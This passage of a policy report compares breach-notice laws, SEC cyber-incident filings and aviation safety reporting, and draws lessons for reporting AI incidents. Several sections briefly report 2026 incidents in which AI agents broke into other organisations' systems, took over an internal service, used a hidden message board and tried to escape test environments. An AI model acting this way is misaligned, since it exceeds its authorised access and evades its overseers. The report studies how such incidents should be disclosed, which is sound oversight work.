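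This contrast existed only because of the law. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, said that without it ChoicePoint wouldn't necessarily have told anybody. She had an interest in crediting her state, but the company's conduct supports her, since it initially notified only the people it had to. If it had voluntarily written to all 145,000 victims at once, the resulting scandal would have been about how it vetted its customers. States might then have regulated data brokers, as Georgia did, rather than everyone who holds personal data.

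Legislators could work from California's existing law, which let them act while people were still angry. Georgia's legislators had a bill based on it within days, and Arkansas had a law within about six weeks. National companies already had to notify their Californian customers, so complying with similar rules in a second state would have cost them relatively little, which may have softened their opposition. In Illinois, though, the Chamber of Commerce and the bankers' association still fought a strict bill and lost.

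The Teale break-in is a partial counterexample, because news of it led to a law when there was no earlier statute to copy. But that law covered only one state, and the legislators who wrote it were among the victims.

ChoicePoint's notice was so effective because residents of one state received a warning that others did not. OpenAI's admission in July 2026 created no such contrast between states. California already had a reporting law for frontier AI, but that law did not force the admission.

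### Did the laws reduce identity theft or breaches?

Romanosky and colleagues studied identity-theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by six-month period in each of the fifty states. Breach-notice laws took effect at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't in the same period. They controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit records. In the version they published in 2011, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

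That estimate changed between versions. The manuscript gives 5.7%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* describes an earlier draft that found no statistically significant effect. A large effect was never likely, because thieves also get personal data from stolen wallets, discarded post and infected home computers. In one study of Secret Service cases, companies were the source in 26.5% of the cases where investigators could identify a source.

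Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with annual data. For 2005 to 2010, they found a fall in identity theft of about 5%, close to the earlier result. For 2005 to 2019, the estimate shrank to about 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The benefit may have faded as criminals found new sources of data, or become too small to detect.

They mainly asked whether the laws prevented breaches. Using a database kept by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, they counted breaches and stolen records in the fifty states and the District of Columbia over 15 years. They again compared states before and after their laws took effect. They found no significant change in either number, including under laws that let victims sue, and the results did not differ between breaches caused by hacking and those caused by employees' mistakes.

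Vaaler and Greenwood describe these as precisely estimated null effects, which seems too strong. Their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the number of breaches that runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For the number of stolen records, the interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold increase. A law that prevented one breach in ten would be worth having, and this study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

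There are three further reasons why the study might miss a real effect:

- Notification laws make companies report breaches that they would once have hidden, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this by leaving out breaches that came from state attorneys general, and still found nothing.
- The duty depends on where the customers live. A company in Alabama with customers in California had a reason to improve its security from 2003, fifteen years before Alabama had a law. Comparing states by their own laws can't detect an improvement that happened everywhere at once.
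- The study dates Connecticut, Florida, Texas and Vermont by later statutes, although Romanosky and colleagues list earlier laws in all four. Treating a state as having no law when it had one tends to push the estimate towards zero.

The second problem affects the identity theft results less. Residents of a state received notices when their own state's law required them, and they could then watch their accounts or freeze their credit. So the laws may have helped people protect themselves, at least for some years, though their effect on corporate security remains unknown. Some of the variation may also come from the laws' details. Vaaler and Greenwood cite work by Kesari that found a significant fall in medical identity theft after California revised its law in 2016, and a second study by Kesari in which effects across the country ranged from helpful to harmful. *Sound and Fury, Signifying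 Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled.

### Criticisms and replies

The law professor Fred Cate warned in 2005 that people who receive too many notices may stop paying attention to them. He later argued that a letter is too little if breaches do real harm, and a needless expense if they don't. Simitian replied that millions of people had learned they were at risk and could act on it. That is true, but it doesn't show how many did. Hoofnagle, who supported notification, thought the right to freeze one's credit record was much more important, because a freeze blocks the thief rather than only informing the victim.

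The usual answer to notice fatigue is to exempt harmless breaches. Bingisser favours such exemptions, because a strict law makes a company notify its customers even when a well-meaning stranger has found a lost disk. But he points out that no state gave companies an objective test of harm. A company has to guess quickly what an unknown intruder intends, and it can avoid an embarrassing notice by deciding that the breach is harmless. The same problem would arise if AI developers had to report only incidents that they themselves considered harmful.

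Businesses complained most about the differences between state laws. After a single breach, a national company may have to comply with up to 51 laws, which differ on what triggers a notice, what it must contain, when it is due and whether officials get a copy. Defenders of state laws reply that variety lets states experiment, and the deadlines and broader definitions that states adopted later give this argument some support. A company can also follow the strictest rules everywhere, though this gets harder when the laws conflict. Illinois, for example, at first required immediate notice even if the police wanted a delay.

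Vaaler and Greenwood report that companies and consumer groups both favour a single federal law. By May 2005, members of Congress had introduced three bills, which differed on how far they would override state law. Twenty years later, Hamilton was still calling for a general federal statute. The states' quick response may have contributed to the delay, because once they had their own laws, any federal bill had to override some part of those laws.

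The early definitions also lasted a long time. In August 2006, AOL published the search records of more than 650,000 subscribers with their names removed. Some searches could still reveal who had made them, but most state laws defined personal information as a name combined with one of a few types of number, so they did not require AOL to tell anyone. The definition came from a bill about identity theft and suited that crime much better than privacy in general.

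By Hamilton's count, 35 states had substantively revised their laws by 2018. Of these, 22 had changed the definition of personal information and another five had changed the definition of a breach. California added medical and health insurance information to its definition of personal information within about five years of its law taking effect. States were slower to add biometric data, such as fingerprints. By 2018, 13 states covered it, and only five of those had done so from the start.

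## What did the first mandatory cyberattack filings teach companies to report?

State breach-notice laws make companies warn the people whose data criminals have stolen. Since 18 December 2023, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has also required most listed companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks. The first companies to file were using similar wording within weeks. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to stop using the new filing for attacks they had not judged serious.

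### The rule

Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular financial reports. The form has numbered items for different kinds of event, and the SEC added Item 1.05 for material cybersecurity incidents. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". A narrow exception covers disclosures that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

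The company describes the incident's nature, scope and timing, along with any material impact it has had or probably will have. If the company doesn't know something yet, it has to say so and amend the filing later.

The SEC kept its existing materiality test, which BakerHostetler's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* sets out. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important when deciding whether to invest, or if news of it would significantly change the total mix of information available to shareholders. Because the test measures importance to investors, an attack that hurts thousands of people can still be immaterial to a large company.

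When companies rehearsed for the rule, they often concluded that very few attacks would be material. Their most common example of a material attack was an outage of more than ten days. But companies were much less selective about what they reported in their first filings.

### The first filers

VF Corporation, a clothing company, filed on the day the rule took effect. Attackers had encrypted some of its systems and stolen personal data, and VF was having trouble fulfilling online orders. V.F. Corporation's *Form 8-K* (2023) reported a material impact on operations but said the company "has not yet determined whether the incident is reasonably likely to materially ..." its finances.

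Microsoft filed a month later. Attackers linked to a foreign state had been in some employees' email accounts, including those of senior leaders, since November. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports no material impact on operations and then repeats VF's 23-word sentence about finances verbatim. The most useful details for investors were in an attached blog post, which named the attackers as a Russian state-sponsored group and explained how they got in. Microsoft submitted the post under a different item, which exempts the contents from one type of legal liability.

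Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) filed three business days after Microsoft and blamed the same group. In HPE's *Form 8-K* (2024), the statement about operations matches Microsoft's exactly, and the one about finances leaves out only two of Microsoft's words.

| Company | Learned of the attack | Filed | Impact on operations | Impact on finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VF | 13 December 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Material | Not yet determined |
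| Microsoft | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | Not material so far | Not yet determined |
| HPE | 12 December 2023 | 24 January 2024 | Not material so far | Not determined |

When HPE filed, it had known about the attack for 43 days and about a related one since June. It gave 19 January, the day Microsoft filed, as the date of the reported event. HPE may have decided to report because Microsoft had, but it didn't explain its timing, and both companies were also dealing with law enforcement.

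Microsoft and HPE used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, to report attacks that they had not found to be material. This was common. BakerHostetler found that the first 18 companies to file under the item all described the financial impact as undetermined or not material. None mentioned harm to their reputation or other impacts that are hard to quantify.

The deadline probably explains much of this. Filing late risks a case against the company, so a company that was going to disclose the attack anyway has little to lose by filing too early. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an attack and filing, even though the deadline runs only from when the company judges the attack material. Companies had feared lawsuits, but shareholders sued only two of the first 26 companies to file and withdrew one of those suits.

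Filings made quickly tended to contain little detail. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) criticizes companies for giving little more than the bare minimum. Half of the 26 companies later amended their filings, as Microsoft did in March 2024 to add what the attackers had done next. Another company first blamed a foreign state, then corrected this to a criminal group.

### The SEC's correction

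SEC staff first objected to the content of the filings. In a letter of 5 January 2024, the SEC (2024) asked VF to describe all material impacts, including any on its suppliers and its reputation. VF amended its filing on 18 January to add details, but according to Debevoise it reported no further material impacts. The next day, Microsoft used the sentence from VF's original filing.

The larger correction came on 21 May from Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They should report any others they chose to disclose under a different item, such as 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements. He argued that investors would otherwise mistake minor attacks for serious ones,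 and vice versa. He said a company should still file under Item 1.05 if an attack was obviously serious but the company could not yet measure its impact, and then amend the filing later.

Gerding's statement had no legal force. His staff followed it with 14 letters to companies by late July, and the filings changed quickly. The table uses Debevoise's counts.

| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
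|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 (2024 only) | 6 | 28 |
| Item 1.05 as a share of the total | 74% | 24% |
| Item 1.05 filers that named a material impact at first | 2 of 17 | 5 of 9 |

Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) gives a different count, which starts in April 2024 and includes 26 companies that filed under Item 8.01 and 15 that filed under Item 1.05. In both counts, most of the later filings were under Item 8.01.

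Gerding had written that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports, and his statement doesn't seem to have discouraged them. The 37 filings after it came from 34 companies, because three filed under both items. That is about four and a half companies a month, the same rate as before it. The reports had moved to another item, and an Item 1.05 filing had become a better sign that an attack was serious.

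The staff had less success challenging the argument behind some of the filings. In July 2024 AT&T reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone records for nearly all its customers, and it repeated VF's wording on undetermined financial impact. The staff asked why it had chosen that item. AT&T replied that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe, and the staff disagreed in an unusually long letter. But Hunton, a law firm, reports that after the staff resisted the first company to make this argument, several others made similar ones without objection.

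Some companies also thought the rule barred them from discussing an attack with anyone, even business partners, beyond what they had filed. Gerding (2024) responded in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* that nothing in the rule forbade this.

### Would lawyers have settled there anyway?

Lawyers might have produced similar filings even if VF had never been attacked. VF had no earlier Item 1.05 filing to copy. It could take most of its sentence from the rule, which refers to "reasonably likely" impacts, financial condition and results of operations. The rule also requires companies to say when they have not determined something. Other lawyers working from the same text and deadline would probably have been just as cautious.

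Companies probably didn't need an example to be vague about their losses, but Microsoft and VF are unlikely to have independently chosen the same 23 words in the same order. Microsoft's lawyers had probably read VF's filing, or both companies had used a template from elsewhere.

The shift from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 is harder to attribute to lawyers alone. The SEC had written in July 2023 that Item 1.05 was "not a voluntary disclosure", and Item 8.01 was available from the start, yet about three-quarters of companies chose Item 1.05 until Gerding objected. They might have switched eventually, and totals for whole periods can't show whether they had already begun to. But they had little reason to hurry, since using the wrong item had done them no obvious harm. Greenberg Traurig also links the shift to the SEC's guidance.

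The early filers' example was therefore easy to replace once an official objected, and it lasted longer where nobody did. The AI disclosures of 2026 were mostly voluntary posts on company websites, so no official was responsible for asking for missing details or telling companies their threshold was wrong. A poor early example could therefore last longer than the one set by the first Item 1.05 filings.

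### AI incidents in Anthropic's share offering

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering document to the SEC and announced the submission (Anthropic, 2026). It found the first three of Claude's break-ins in July and published its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October. The planned offering may also help explain Anthropic's openness that summer. Investors can bring claims against a company that leaves out something important when selling shares, so hiding the break-ins would have been riskier for Anthropic than for a developer with no offering planned.

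The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also listed a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI as a risk, even if its own models had done no harm. Anthropic evidently expects its competitors' incidents to hurt it, which gives it a reason to care how they report them.

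A company protects itself by listing every risk it can think of, so the length of a disclosure is a poor measure of its candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the filing repetitive and thought it played down the danger. In his reading, Anthropic mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly.

The warning that Ortutay quotes also describes what could happen, although Claude had already broken into four organisations' systems. The SEC has objected to this kind of wording before. In October 2024 it settled with four technology companies over their disclosures about a large hacking campaign, and it accused one of them of presenting risks as hypothetical after they had materialised. Two SEC commissioners dissented, saying the agency was judging the companies in hindsight. Anthropic is in a better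 position than that company because it had published all four break-ins before it filed, so investors could take them into account. The same wording would be more misleading if a company had kept the incidents private.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to publish a second document for the public. Offering documents are meant for investors, so his objection applies more to the law than to Anthropic. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, so it has less excuse than most companies for disclosing only what investors need.

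### Do AI developers have a separate duty to disclose?

Item 1.05 appears to have stayed in force through late 2026, although the SEC has been cutting back other disclosure requirements. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked how to stop requiring companies to disclose immaterial information, with comments due by April. One idea Mondaq lists is to simplify companies' annual cybersecurity descriptions, to avoid "shaming" them into changing their practices. By November the SEC had also proposed changes to executive pay disclosure, which WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes as the biggest overhaul since 2006.

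The rule covers an AI incident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident. As JD Supra quotes the definition, this means an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's systems. It must also endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit this unevenly:

- OpenAI's agents took control of one of its internal services in July 2026. This would probably count, because the definition doesn't require a human attacker. But OpenAI was privately held, so it had no duty to file.
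- Claude's break-ins mainly endangered other organisations' systems. Any duty to file would more naturally have fallen on the victims, if they were listed companies.
- ChatGPT's sycophancy involved no breach of any system, so the rule would not have covered it, however much harm it did.
- Grok's outburst in May 2025 might have counted, because xAI attributed it to an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

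An incident that fits the definition must be reported only if it also matters to investors. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so few break-ins would cost enough to be material. Gerding also told companies to consider their reputation and possible investigations, which could make a smaller incident material, especially for a company that sells itself on safety. Anthropic has had a duty to file since it went public in November 2026, and it will be the first to judge whether an incident is material.

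A listed developer could also report an AI incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no materiality test, but it would have to be truthful about what it already knew. Debevoise cites Flagstar, a bank that used Item 8.01 in January 2021 to report that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. It had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. In 2024 Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

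## What do aviation's reporting systems, and cybersecurity's versions of them, show?

The SEC's rule requires companies to describe cyberattacks to investors who may then sue them, and many of the filings contain little detail. American aviation has a system designed to get fuller accounts. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and warns whoever can fix the problem. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting that would borrow from aviation.

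### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Air traffic control had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only on a later part of the approach.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, learned that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other carriers. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United.

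United had made some use of its near miss, but the warning had no effect on how other airlines handled their own near misses. It changed national practice only after an accident investigation had connected it with 92 deaths. The idea of a national reporting system had already come up in 1958, at the hearings on creating the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

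The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, five months after the crash. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they have good reason not to confess to it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's recognition that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. NASA's researchers designed it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and it still works on those principles.

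*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that early design choices in AI matter because they shape later policy. The history of ASRS supports this only in part. The FAA's first design lasted eleven months, and the second has lasted fifty years. A first attempt may be easier to replace if reporting is voluntary, because the people running it can't force anyone to put up with its flaws.

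### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, and no event is too minor. NASA then handles it as follows:

1. The reporter sends a form online or by post. A strip at the top holds the name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date it arrived. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to correct it. NASA can't order a correction.
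4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to clarify a point.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
6. The finished record goes into a database that anyone can search.

A reporter therefore has to trust NASA for only a limited time. Once the original report is gone, nobody can leak the reporter's name or demand it in a lawsuit.

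The safe harbour has two parts. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it also waives the fine or licence suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it. The FAA can still put a finding of violation on the record.

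These terms give pilots a practical reason to report. In the D/(D + P) rule, confidentiality makes D, the loss from disclosing, very small. A pilot who doesn't file risks the full penalty if a controller noticed the error, which raises P. Filing is therefore the better choice even when the chance of discovery is low.

NASA makes important exceptions to this protection, passing reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB with the names still attached. Pilots get protection for mistakes that others can learn from, but can't use it to escape responsibility for a crash. American aviation therefore leaves learning and accountability to separate institutions, which fits Wei and Heim's doubts about combining them.

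### Ten thousand reports a month

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It received 106,087 in all of 2023 and 8,846 in February 2026, a quieter month. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the February reports. By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

Many alerts concern small things. In 2023, one led Los Angeles airport to repaint and move a marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. Another revealed that a published chart and the controllers' own chart showed different directions for a holding pattern. A regulator that collected only reports of serious harm would have received neither report. NASA can accept such minor reports because its analysts sort them before anyone else has to read them.

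The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. In 2023, NASA called the surge in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be right, but more reports can also mean more hazards or more flights. NASA's total fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A fall can also have several causes. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers separate programmes among charter operators, whose reports dropped from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggests seasonal weather, safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. If an AI developer publishes more incidents than its rivals, readers can't conclude from the total that its models behave worse.

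NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is unknowable, but it credits ASRS reports with contributing to the 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to better training in how crews work together. The safer approaches that followed the TWA crash can't be credited to ASRS alone, because the FAA also began to require ground-proximity warnings in airliners soon after the crash and clarified the rules on when crews may descend.

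The system's influence on other reporting schemes is easier to trace. Britain started a confidential programme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. The UN's aviation agency added voluntary reporting to its international standards, and NASA now runs a similar system for American railways. These systems spread much more slowly than breach-notice laws did after the ChoicePoint scandal. A legislature can copy another state's statute in weeks, but a confidential system needs expert staff, money and an operator that people trust.

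### Compulsory reports and investigations

Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its evidence, its findings and a probable cause. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts to its investigations, but their lawyers can't take part. The NTSB's conclusions are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

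METR had much less power than the NTSB when it investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, because it needed OpenAI to agree to the terms. The NTSB can investigate the next crash without an airline's goodwill, so it has less reason to be lenient. Companies still influence the NTSB's work by supplying expertise it lacks, and an AI investigator would probably depend on developers in the same way.

The European Union makes reporting compulsory for many events less serious than an accident. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They have 72 hours after learning of the event to report it, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it sends a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should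 normally finish the analysis within three months. Staff can report lesser events voluntarily.

Employers aren't allowed to punish staff for what they report. Governments generally can't bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The reports go into a European database that authorities share but the public can't search. National authorities publish summaries.

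The European rules set separate deadlines for reporting an event and for explaining it. OpenAI's September 2026 framework has deadlines only for publication. A developer could follow the European model by telling affected parties within days and publishing the causes months later.

### When the hazard is an attacker

European aviation applied a similar design to hacking. Part-IS, the information-security rules of the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has taken effect in stages since October 2025. An airline, airport or manufacturer must tell its authority as soon as it knows of a cyber incident or a weakness that may significantly endanger flight safety. It must send a report within 72 hours and later describe what it did to recover. Because the rules cover weaknesses, an organization can have to report before anyone has attacked. The reports stay with the authorities, partly because publishing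 an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. If hackers steal an airline's customer data without affecting flights, the airline's duty to report comes from privacy law instead.

In late 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told airports and airlines to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 24 hours. A company usually knows little about an intruder after one day, so a report this early can help CISA warn others but can't explain much. The public sees no regular account of these reports, so outsiders can't judge how well airlines comply.

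### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government also tried to copy the NTSB. It set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with members from government agencies and private companies, to investigate major cyber incidents and publish what it learned. The board published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j (2022), a group of young hackers called Lapsus$ (2023), and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service by attackers linked to China (2024).

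The third report shows what an outside investigator can add to a company's own account. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the attackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board also concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, conclusions Microsoft was unlikely to publish about itself.

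But the board couldn't establish how the attackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know either. In its earlier Log4j review, the board had found no authoritative source on how often attackers used the flaw, since many organisations did not collect that information and most reporting was voluntary. The board had no subpoena power. Some of its members worked for companies that competed with, or sold to, the ones under review, and had to step aside from some cases. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds hacking campaign, which the order creating it had named as its first subject.

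In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board never published a report on the intrusions. Its authority came from an executive order, so the administration could end its work without asking Congress. The NTSB gets its powers from statute, which makes it much harder to disband in the middle of an investigation.

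### Four years without a final rule

Congress tried to fill the gap in information with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concern over SolarWinds and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. Once the rule takes effect, companies in sectors such as energy and health care will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

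The Act gives companies that report a broad safe harbour. Regulators can't base enforcement solely on what a company reports, nobody can sue a company merely for filing, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't report, and information it gets that way loses much of the protection. CISA is also supposed to publish anonymised summaries every quarter.

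None of this was in effect in late 2026. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, which presumably excludes reporting duties imposed by other agencies, such as the TSA.

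The delay comes mainly from disputes over the rule's scope and its overlap with other rules. CISA's proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists disputes over who must report, what triggers a report, how long companies must keep records and how the rule fits with existing duties. The law firm notes that the final text is not public. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports the National Cyber Director's assurance that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule with existing duties. If legislators wait while several reporting rules develop, they may have to spend years reconciling them.

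| System | What it collects | What it publishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary reports from individuals | Alerts, a newsletter and anonymous records | How often hazards occur |
| NTSB | Accident notices; evidence by subpoena if necessary | Findings, evidence and recommendations | Most near misses |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Compulsory and voluntary reports | Summaries | Events that staff don't recognise or report |
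| Part-IS | Cyber incidents and weaknesses that endanger flights | No individual reports | Attacks without a risk to flight safety |
| TSA requirements | Notices within 24 hours | No regular account | Causes that emerge later |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Voluntary evidence about selected incidents | Three reports | The source of the stolen Microsoft key; the telephone intrusions |
| Critical infrastructure act | No compulsory reports yet | Quarterly summaries, once in force | Everything companies have kept private since 2022 |

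### Would NASA's method work for AI?

Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI incident reports than for aviation reports. Hundreds of pilots could have complained about the same confusing runway marking, so removing the name is usually enough to hide the reporter. But only a few companies train frontier models. If an anonymous report in July 2026 had described hundreds of agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models, readers would have known which company's agents they were.

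Removing more detail from an incident report would make it less useful. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a security report about an AI agent should contain. Their answers included the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much it could do without supervision. The paper recommends describing every step that led to the incident, because an agent may combine tools and outside data in a way that never occurred in testing. Such a record would probably identify the developer even if it didn't name the company.

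However, ASRS protects individuals, and it never depended on hiding which airlines exist. An AI version could also take reports from employees. The OpenAI staff who saw an agent using an improvised message board in May could have told an outside body without giving their names to the public or their managers. The FAA's waiver would do little for them because AI engineers have no licence to lose. They would worry more about their jobs, so the European ban on punishing staff for reporting is a better model.

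Rivalry is a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings than it may seem. Airlines compete, but they share airports, controllers and aircraft types, so a hazard to one is often a hazard to others. AI developers train separate models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both used tests from Irregular that were mistakenly open to the internet. Similarly, in 1974 two airlines faced the same misleading clearance. The warning was passed on faster in 2026, when Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Other developers' incidents are also a risk to Anthropic's own business, according to its offering document, so it has some reason to help them avoid failures.

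The bigger problem was that nobody noticed the first incidents in these tests for about three months. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, but an AI agent can break into a company without anyone watching, and a voluntary system can't collect reports of events that nobody has seen. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the EU's six-month minimum for keeping AI logs may be too short for attacks that build up slowly. Anthropic found Claude's January break-in after about seven months, and might never have found it if it had deleted its test logs after six.

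Normal operation is also much easier to define in aviation than for AI agents. A crew has an assigned route and altitude, and a controller can measure how far the aircraft strays from them. AI agents often reach a goal in ways that nobody planned, which is part of what makes them useful. Developers could agree that an agent breaking into another company's systems is an incident, but some might report each failed attempt to leave a test environment while others call it an expected test result.

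In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of doubtful episodes. A system like ASRS could handle that many reports, since it normally receives as many in a few months. But agents' transcripts can be far too long for people to read in full, unlike the short accounts that pilots write. A central body would probably need AI to do much of its screening, as METR's team did, and would then have to check whether that AI was reliable.

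In cybersecurity, attackers can read published warnings and change tactics. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also feared that reporting systems could leak or be attacked directly. A database of unrepaired weaknesses in frontier models would be a valuable target. Destroying original reports, as NASA does, reduces that danger, but investigators may later need the originals to reproduce an AI incident or prove who was responsible.

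Existing cyber rules also tend to assume that an outsider attacks a system and that its operator is the victim. Pustozerova and colleagues contrast this with safety reporting, which aims to protect outsiders from the AI system itself. In the summer's incidents, the developer operated the system that caused the harm. A rule requiring only victims to report would have applied to Hugging Face, if to anyone. The organisations that hadn't noticed Claude's break-ins would have reported nothing. CISA's new voluntary form, released in November 2026, asks about malware, deception, hacking techniques and insiders, and classifies the activity using a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The form would record how the agents got into Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar habits.

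### Singapore's proposal

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI might eventually need layers of safeguards like those in civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). A few days later, Singapore, 21 other countries and the European Commission jointly backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which refers to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". Most of what the public knew about such cases came from the developers and their victims, so the reference is fairly direct evidence that the summer's disclosures influenced governments.

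On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test secure ways to collect and exchange it before considering anything wider. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him comparing the proposal with how aviation studies incidents and near misses.

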